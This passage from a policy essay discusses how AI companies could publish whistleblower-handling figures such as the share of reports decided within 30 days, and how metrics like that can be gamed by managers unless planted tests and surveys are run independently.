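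Companies may object to publishing even these figures. The Information reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and others have lobbied against laws with whistleblower protections, arguing that the laws could expose trade secrets. One unnamed company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter when AIWI asked AI companies to publish their policies. But the share of reports decided within 30 days contains no trade secrets, though a full case file might well.

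All these measures will become less reliable if managers' bonuses depend on them. Managers judged on speed can close cases without investigating them, and managers judged on the share of reports that are well-founded can discourage uncertain ones. Combining the measures helps, because the planted tests should catch careless closures and the survey should show whether employees feel discouraged from reporting. The people who run those two checks should therefore not work for the managers whose results they measure, and their pay should not depend on what they find.
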